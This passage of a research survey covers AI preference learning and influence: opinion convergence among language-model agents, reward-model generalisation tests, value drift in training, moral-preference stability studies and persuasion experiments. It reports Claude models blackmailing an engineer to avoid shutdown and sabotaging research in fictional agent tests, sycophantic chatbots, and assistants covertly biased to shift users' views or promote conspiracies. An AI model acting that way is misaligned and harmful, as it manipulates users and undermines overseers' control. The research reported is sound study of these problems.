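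Applying the theorem to values also requires assuming that questions about values have correct answers, which people can observe with some noise. A user can observe how rested she feels, but it's unclear what would count as a noisy observation of how much children owe their parents, or what would make the group's final view false. The mechanism may still apply to values, because people become more certain of a moral view when others seem to share it, and they can mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for agreement.

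### A hundred language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with language models to study beliefs expressed in words. One hundred agents held opinions on a topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to the group's opinions. The agents and the authority all used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

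On all four topics the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions. (They also looked for it in logs of real chatbot use.)

The instructions explain some of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, gave them a level of trust such as "moderately high", and asked for each belief in fewer than ten words. They also required an unambiguous stance and barred the agents from calling the issue complex. An agent following these instructions can't easily keep a moderate view, and it receives no evidence from outside the loop that might change its mind.

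In an earlier design by Qiu and colleagues, simulated users consulted a tutor and added what they had learned to a shared list of 100 statements. The program dropped the statements that the users ranked lowest. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the program from dropping statements, so they abandoned the design and reported why.

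In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of language models converged in opinion much more strongly than the human groups they simulated. The researchers recruited 2,832 people living in the United States and put them in groups of four, each of which discussed one of 107 contested topics. Each person gave a private opinion, exchanged posts and messages with the other three in turn, and then gave a private opinion again. The researchers simulated the same groups with "digital twins", language models given each participant's background, first opinion and reasons for it. Fine-tuning the models on the human conversations reduced the difference in convergence, but discrepancies remained in how opinions changed.

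A language model's biases can also determine which opinion a group settles on. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that agents told to argue for a perspective drift towards their model's biases, and *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes a bias towards scientific truth. The choice of model also affects how opinions change. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's averaging rule closely, and agents running on Mistral Large followed it least closely. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) found that opinions jumped more sharply than in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where they change gradually. So although Qiu and colleagues' simulation shows that a loop through a trusted authority can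 produce convergence, the same loop might have a much weaker effect on 100 people.

### Results under weaker assumptions

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving the meaning. They found that the models shifted the opinions in many of the posts in a consistent direction, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. They then added such shifts to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so that users see each other's posts after the AI has edited them. In this model, AI can influence a population without a backward pull, an unknown truth or simulated people.

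In a simple version of the model, each user gives a weight of 0.3 to her starting opinion, and the AI's editing moves every post a tenth of the way towards a position the AI treats as neutral. Readers absorb the shift and write posts that reflect it, which the AI then shifts too. The population's average opinion eventually moves 1.9 times as far as a single round of editing would move it. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

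That shift is reversible. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people always keep some attachment to their starting opinions, so without the AI the population can settle in only one state, and switching the AI off would return it there. Permanent lock-in therefore depends on how people form opinions. It occurs in Qiu and colleagues' model because repetition can increase the weight of evidence without limit, and it disappears if people keep a fixed attachment to the views they held before the AI arrived. Real people probably keep some attachment, but a generation that grew up with the AI would have no earlier views to return to.

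Sycophancy is also a concern in a model with more careful users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly and a chatbot that has no view of its own to promote, but sometimes picks whichever report, true or false, will best confirm what she has just said. If she takes its reports as impartial, she can still become more and more certain of something false. Unlike in Tomašev and colleagues' equations, sycophancy changes what the user believes in this model.

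Their case for faster learning is less secure, because it concerns an assistant that learns from one user. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single AI system that learns from everybody and feeds its summary back to them. People average opinions as in DeGroot's model and listen mostly to their own group, so the larger group's opinions already count for too much. A system that updates quickly picks up this distortion and passes it back to the population, while one that updates slowly keeps more of what people believed before they influenced each other.

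Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a critical speed of updating. Below it, a designer can choose from a range of weights for the two groups that bring the final consensus closer to the truth, however segregated the groups are (within limits) and however much each relies on the AI. Above it, no range of weights works across all these societies. Fast updating may still help in a particular society, but the designer would need to know a good deal about that society first. The proof assumes that some of the societies are markedly segregated. If one group is twice the size of the other, for example, they must include some in which people are more than 40 times as likely to connect within their own group as outside it.

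Separate systems, each learning about one topic from the group that knows most about it, did better than having no AI, however quickly they updated. Replacing them with a single system made the consensus on at least one topic worse. Frequently retraining an assistant on its own user's latest views can therefore reduce her lag, but frequently retraining one model on everybody's views may reinforce what the largest group already believes.

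## Experiments on reward models outside their training data

The coverage bound puts an upper limit on a preference model's error when the mix of cases changes, but doesn't give the actual error. To measure that, researchers train a reward model on one set of comparisons, then test it on comparisons held back from that set and on a different set about the same quality, such as helpfulness. A model that does well on the held-back comparisons but badly on the other set has learned something peculiar to the set it was trained on.

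### Six datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on six public datasets, using reward models built from Llama and Qwen. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness. Anthropic Helpful records which of two answers people chose, HelpSteer3 contains graded judgements from several annotators, and UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. The other three, Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, concern harmlessness.

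The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on the helpfulness datasets. Each figure is the share of test pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the answer marked as better in the dataset. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.2% | 71.9% | 58.4% |
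| UltraFeedback | 69.7% | 77.4% | 63.0% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 65.4% | 75.2% | 71.3% |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79% on held-back data from that dataset but only 58% on Anthropic Helpful, which is little better than guessing. A developer who tested only on the held-back data would have had no sign of this drop. About 8 of the 21 points lost reflect a harder test, since even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 71% on it. The other 13 were lost because the model was trained on a different dataset.

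Measured in this second way, the drop in agreement averages 5.2 points over both model families and all six datasets. It is much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0). The harmlessness average is low partly because some models gained from the change. A Llama model trained on RAIL agreed with 96.5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test labels, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself agreed with 89.3%.

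### A student that falls below its teacher

Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the labels come from a weaker model. Safety researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The team split each training set in half and trained a small "teacher" on one half with its original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter "student" learned only from those labels.

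They also tried a remedy called representation anchoring. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, and computes the score from those. Le and colleagues suspected that training on a single dataset pulls the hidden states towards features peculiar to that dataset, and away from more general ones the model already had. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalised the student for moving away from it:

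total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the copy's hidden states

They set λ to 0.0001 because stronger anchoring generally made the results worse. The copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer.

Here are the results for Qwen with HelpSteer3 as the training data:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1.7 billion parameters) | 75.7% | 67.4% | 59.4% |
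| Student without anchoring | 72.7% | 67.6% | 59.4% |
| Student with anchoring | 76.1% | 72.1% | 56.8% |
| Same-sized model trained on the original labels | 79.2% | 71.9% | 58.4% |

The anchored student beats its teacher by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3, which is less than the variation between training runs, and by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic Helpful, it scores 2.6 points below the teacher. Someone who tested the student only on its own data and one other dataset could have concluded that it was better everywhere.

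Poor labels do not explain this, because the model trained on the original labels also does worse than the small teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the strength of the anchoring or the layer it applied to did not help. Perhaps the larger models learned HelpSteer3's particular idea of a helpful answer more thoroughly, and that idea suits Anthropic Helpful less well. A result from a rival method fits this guess. In that method, the large model writes reasons based on general principles, and the teacher uses them to choose labels. A student trained that way scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, well above every model in the table, but only 64.2% on HelpSteer3.

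Anchoring worked better in other tests. For example, it raised the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the tests on unfamiliar datasets, students without anchoring scored 6.4 points below a model trained directly on the target dataset, and anchored students scored 5.5 points below. An ordinary model trained on the original labels of a dataset other than the target scored 5.2 points below, so anchoring removes most of the extra loss caused by a weak teacher but leaves the loss from changing datasets roughly unchanged.

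### What a drop in accuracy can mean

The datasets differ in too many other ways for these drops to be attributed to a clash between the values of different groups of raters. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs but in only 34% of RAIL pairs. Le and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate the effects of prompts, style, labelling method and preferences. Even if the same ten people had judged a set of long reports and a set of text messages, a model trained on one set might well do badly on the other.

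Reward models also lose accuracy on subjects where values hardly matter, such as mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on who is judging. *MASPRM* (2025) used a reward model to guide AI agents through mathematics and general-knowledge problems. When the reward model was trained on a different dataset on the same subject, performance fell by 5.8 points on average compared with training on the target dataset. This figure measures success at solving problems, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.2 points above.

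Some of the loss seems to come from how poorly the training data covers the test cases. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) fitted simple reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. A measure of how well the training comparisons connect to the test cases helped explain which models did worse, even after accounting for the size of the learned score differences. To isolate the effect of values, an experimenter would have to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the judges. Demographic audits of reward models come closer to doing this.

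None of these results is evidence of lock-in, because new judgements could still correct the fitted values that were wrong for the new cases. When the Qwen model learned from Anthropic Helpful instead of HelpSteer3, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 58% to 71%.

### Requests that state a preference

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested reward models on requests that included the user's preference, so a model's errors could not be explained by a lack of information about what the user wanted. Their benchmark has 1,097 cases. In each, language models wrote four answers to the same question in clearly different styles, varying in how formal, concise, technical, objective and tightly organised they were. A model then wrote a new prompt to fit each answer. For example, when the question was what "armed robbery" means, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for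 an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

A reward model passes a case if it gives its highest score to the answer that fits the prompt. The best of 24 reward models passed 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. In comparisons of two answers, where guessing gives 50%, the best reached 69.97%. These models score a prompt and an answer together, so nothing in their design prevented them from getting every case right.

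Model size did not help much. The best model at picking one answer from four was a general language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the answers, but a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters scored within about a tenth of a point of it. The larger model was also less consistent when Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways. It ranked the four answers in the same order all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the smaller one. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

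The benchmark measures taste in prose more than moral values. It is entirely in English, and language models wrote both the requests and the answers, though Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the cases by hand. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes a reward model will adapt to people it was not fitted to, because users seldom state what they want as plainly as these prompts do.

### Values inherited from the base model

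Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model, the base model, by replacing the part that picks the next word with a part that outputs a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the scores keep traces of the base model even after fitting.

Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Developers had built some of the models on Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Psychologists have lists of words about agency, the pursuit of one's own goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and about communion, or relationships with others (such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and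 communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. In earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, one developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same comparisons, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

The same difference appears in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. To find the words that separate two models most, Christian and colleagues used the probabilities p and q that Gemma and Llama give to a word as the answer:

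score = (p + q) / 2 × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. A word that both models give a tiny probability scores close to zero, however large the ratio between the two probabilities. Out of about 85,500 words and symbols, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

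Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. More data brought the models closer together, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference, and HelpSteer3's training set has fewer than 18,000. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, with a method that deliberately preserves the base model's hidden states.

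That last result raises a doubt about representation anchoring, which works similarly. Keeping a reward model close to its starting point may preserve the base model's values along with its useful general features. Le and colleagues measured agreement with labels, a measure that would not reveal this.

The people who supply comparisons are only one source of a reward model's values. The base model's leanings seem to settle questions that their choices leave open, so the reward model would still inherit some of those leanings even if its developer sampled raters perfectly. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, although Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that found the same patterns in longer answers. It also shows only that two models differ, not which is closer to what people want.

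### Which stage of training sets a model's stances

A base model usually then goes through the same two stages as InstructGPT, imitation of example answers followed by preference training on comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

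Imitation changed the models' stances quickly. When a Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became more supportive of immigration, by 15 points. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody chose them for the views on immigration they contain. Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote WildChat's answers and was known for avoiding firm positions.

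Preference training on standard datasets then changed stances much less. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO, a common algorithm for training against a reward model, and by 27 points under SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal or absent, which is a fair description of the abortion results but less so of the climate results.

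Their explanation is that the two answers in a standard comparison usually take the same position and differ in tone or detail, so the choice between them carries little information about values. To test this, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the same side as preferred each time. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO had no effect, probably because of the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

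Regular retraining may therefore not keep an assistant up to date. Suppose public opinion on immigration shifts and a company collects new comparisons. If both answers in every pair take the old position, the raters cannot express the new one, and the retrained assistant will keep its old position. The company would have to notice this problem before it could fix it, either by including answers that disagree or by changing the example answers.

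Stances are a rough measure of values. Someone who opposes immigration for economic reasons counts the same here as someone who opposes it for cultural reasons, although their values differ.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic had its own coverage problem with Claude 4. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent with software tools, it sometimes did seriously unethical things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of the human-feedback data was ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when people used the models mainly for chatting.

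Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | 3% |
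| Nearly three times as many of those examples | 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 1% |

Showing the right action in situations very like the test had surprisingly little effect, while adding the reasons for it had far more. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in them and the AI only gives advice. Claude rewrote each answer in that set to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

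The two approaches differed most on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on examples like the tests lowered the test score but didn't improve the audit results, so it mainly made the tests less informative. The model trained on advice did best on the audit. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like examples and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

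The models in these experiments learned from written examples rather than people's choices between answers, and the standard of good behaviour came from a company's document, so the experiments do not test preference fitting directly. However, when the team used Anthropic's own preference model to select the training examples, the results were worse than with a language model told what to look for. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was badly calibrated for such situations. A preference comparison also resembles the least effective examples in the table, since it records which answer is better but not why. Preference data that included raters' reasons might carry over to new situations more reliably, but that would need its own test. Better generalisation would also spread mistakes further if the principles were wrong.

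Kutasov and colleagues also got good results with another method, training the model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting results.

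### Robots that infer a purpose

Robotics researchers have also tried to recover the reason behind a choice, starting from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn to pack paintbrushes, although the person wanted it to pack art supplies. If it is then offered modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, it has no basis for choosing the clay. It may even choose the scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, or the toothbrush, which has a similar name.

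In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a language model, GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with other ways of moving in the same scene and writes down the purpose that would explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets an unfamiliar object, the language model decides whether the object serves that purpose. If it does, the robot treats the object as though it were the paintbrush, and otherwise as irrelevant. The method changes only the description of the scene that the robot gives to the learned reward function, not the function itself.

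Amin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four tasks involving more than 50 objects in total, and measured how often it correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. In every task, it did better than methods based on similar appearance or similar names. It beat the next best method by about 7% for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by about 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer, where the same objects could serve several purposes. A version in which the language model matched objects without first inferring a purpose did worse. On a real robot arm, the method correctly favoured packing the clay and putting a phone away as a valuable.

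Instructions can also help a robot interpret demonstrations. A robot told only to "stay away" can't tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person, and a demonstration alone may fit all three. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines the two, using the instruction to work out which features of the scene matter and the demonstration to learn what to do about them. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

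Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour reveals values only with further assumptions, and in *GIFT* the language model supplies them. This works well for art supplies, because most people agree on what belongs in that category. The category "valuables" is less clear. The method treats a diamond ring as valuable and a paper ring as worthless, which would be wrong if the owner's daughter had made the paper ring. Amin and colleagues note that the language model sometimes infers a purpose that is too broad or too narrow, and that the robot does not yet hold back or ask when it is unsure.

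## Experiments on whether people's preferences stay the same

Researchers who test reward models assume that people's recorded choices reflect stable preferences. They can check this only by asking the same people again, which two studies did with questions about who should receive a donated kidney.

### The same patients, several times over

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues showed members of the public pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. People could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, over a period of up to two weeks.

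Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In one pair, the first patient has no children, doesn't drink and has no criminal record, but is obese. The second has three children, had one drink a day, has committed two serious crimes and is of normal weight. The two are otherwise alike. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight facts favour the same patient, and in the two hardest, four facts favour each patient.

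Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the results cover the 404 of those who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they went against their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do so between 34% and 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because a person's usual answer is defined as the one they gave more often.

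The earlier *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with far fewer people, 19 in one experiment and 52 in another, over up to ten sessions. People kept to their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but went against it 10 to 14% of the time on the four pairs where people disagreed substantially (the abstract gives 10 to 18%). Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all the repeated pairs.

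These reversals do not seem careless. In the larger experiment, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on the answers that went against their usual one. The best predictor of a reversal was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and on the divisive pairs, people changed their answers most often when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

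A preference model can handle this kind of wavering, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows for it and stray answers average out over many questions. A change in how much each fact matters to a person would be more serious, because the old scores would be wrong.

### Whether the weights change too

Keswani and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Agreement between two models fell as the time between their sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time gap accounts for less than 2% of the variation in agreement.

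Sixty choices also determine a person's weights only roughly, so two models of the same person will disagree even if her preferences never change. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who apply one fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on about 89% of pairs. In the larger experiment, models of the same real person agreed on 80 to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model, and models of two different people agreed on 73 to 78%. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would probably have appeared even if the person had applied one fixed rule perfectly. The rest includes random wavering as well as any real change.

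Neither source of error should grow with the time between sessions, so the small correlation in the kidney study probably reflects some shift in how people chose. To see what kind of shift, Keswani and colleagues split the 404 people at the median on each of two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how well their session models agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Pattern |
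|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts at the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more facts at the start, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many facts in much the same way throughout, with noisy answers |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

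The last pattern may be partly noise. People in that group answered faster than those in the third, which suggests less deliberation. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total movement of their weights, but that total adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never fall.

Instability makes people harder to predict. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. With one small language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, though GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how much their answers varied, and no model can predict random answers.

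A better sign of preference drift is that the error rate for the least stable group rose by a few percentage points as the number of questions since training increased. This happened with models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the trend for the second was just short of statistical significance.

### A change of mind or a tired mind

Suppose Ana sees the pair described above ten times. She chooses the patient with three children the first six times and the other patient the last four. Ben also chooses the patient with three children six times out of ten, but in no particular order. Both score 60% on the measure of stability.

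The order of the answers distinguishes Ana's shift from Ben's wavering, but it doesn't explain why Ana shifted. She would make the same choices whether she had decided that a criminal record matters more than she first thought, or had tired of reading eight facts about each patient and started looking only at the criminal record.

The same doubt applies to everyone who simplified, nearly half of the people analysed. If they were tired, a developer should rely on their early answers, when they still took everything into account. But people often work out what they care about by making choices, and if that happened here, their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues note that people with steady models and noisy answers are also hard to interpret. They may not have settled views yet, or they may think such a decision deserves a fresh look each time.

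Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Their data suggest that this will help only to a limited extent. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, and those with the steadiest answers reported using more facts than their choices reflected. This difference between the groups was borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

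The design gives researchers another way to separate noise from changes in people's preferences. Few people revise a moral view within 22 minutes, so researchers can estimate noise from the reversals within a session. Any extra reversals between sessions would suggest a slower change. Researchers could then use shorter sessions to estimate how much of the noise comes from fatigue.

Both studies asked laypeople hypothetical questions about allocating kidneys. Transplant surgeons who have made such decisions for years may have much more stable preferences. In the larger study, two-thirds of the participants who passed the attention checks did not provide three valid sessions, and those who did may have been unusually patient. The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which is too short to reveal the changes that surveys track over decades.

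### Writing and arguing with an AI system

Nobody tried to influence the participants in the kidney studies. To study induced preference change, researchers randomly assign some people to an AI system that favours a position and compare their views afterwards with those of a control group.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good.

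In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistants moved attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, enough to take a person from the middle of the population past about 8% of the others. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those whose own view the assistant opposed. But the survey came in the same session as the writing, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

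*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views on these topics are closer to moral values than an opinion of social media is. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not help.

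Open argument can have larger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the data from Costello and colleagues' 2024 paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes screening rules that differed between the paper and the analysis, and stray rows in the published data. The team posted corrected data that September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and reported essentially the same results.

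That experiment moved people towards the truth, but the same technique can also move them away from it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which researchers told language models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory. In this case, later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

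A system that learns about its users might persuade them better. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further towards its side than human opponents did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest.

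The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the personal details than without them. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdraws this result because of a calculation error. The corrected difference still favours personalisation, but chance could plausibly explain it (P = 0.07).

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion on British political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 10 points out of 100, compared with 7 for a written message from the same model, which makes conversation 41% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The effect faded faster than in the conspiracy experiment, perhaps because a person who has learned that a claim is false has a reason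 to keep rejecting it, whereas the effect of an argument about policy can be weakened by other arguments she hears later.

Most of these experiments measure opinions on a single policy or claim, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. The closest evidence on values comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which found shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least 14 days.

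People's stated attitudes may also be a poor guide to their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A system that infers preferences from actions could therefore record a new preference in someone whose opinion had hardly changed.

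### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure the persuasive exchange took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The usual margin of error reaches zero, and the effect is statistically significant only on a test for a shift in the intended direction alone. At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted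 by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered it. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words, and a passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

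The effect also showed no sign of building up from week to week. This is evidence against a simple reading of models like the one by Tomašev and colleagues, in which an assistant influences its user at every step. The influence may be real but too infrequent to build up, or it may fade between conversations. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The users' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101.

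Participants with the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it no less during the study. A company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, for instance by training a model to persuade, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice the persuasion. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

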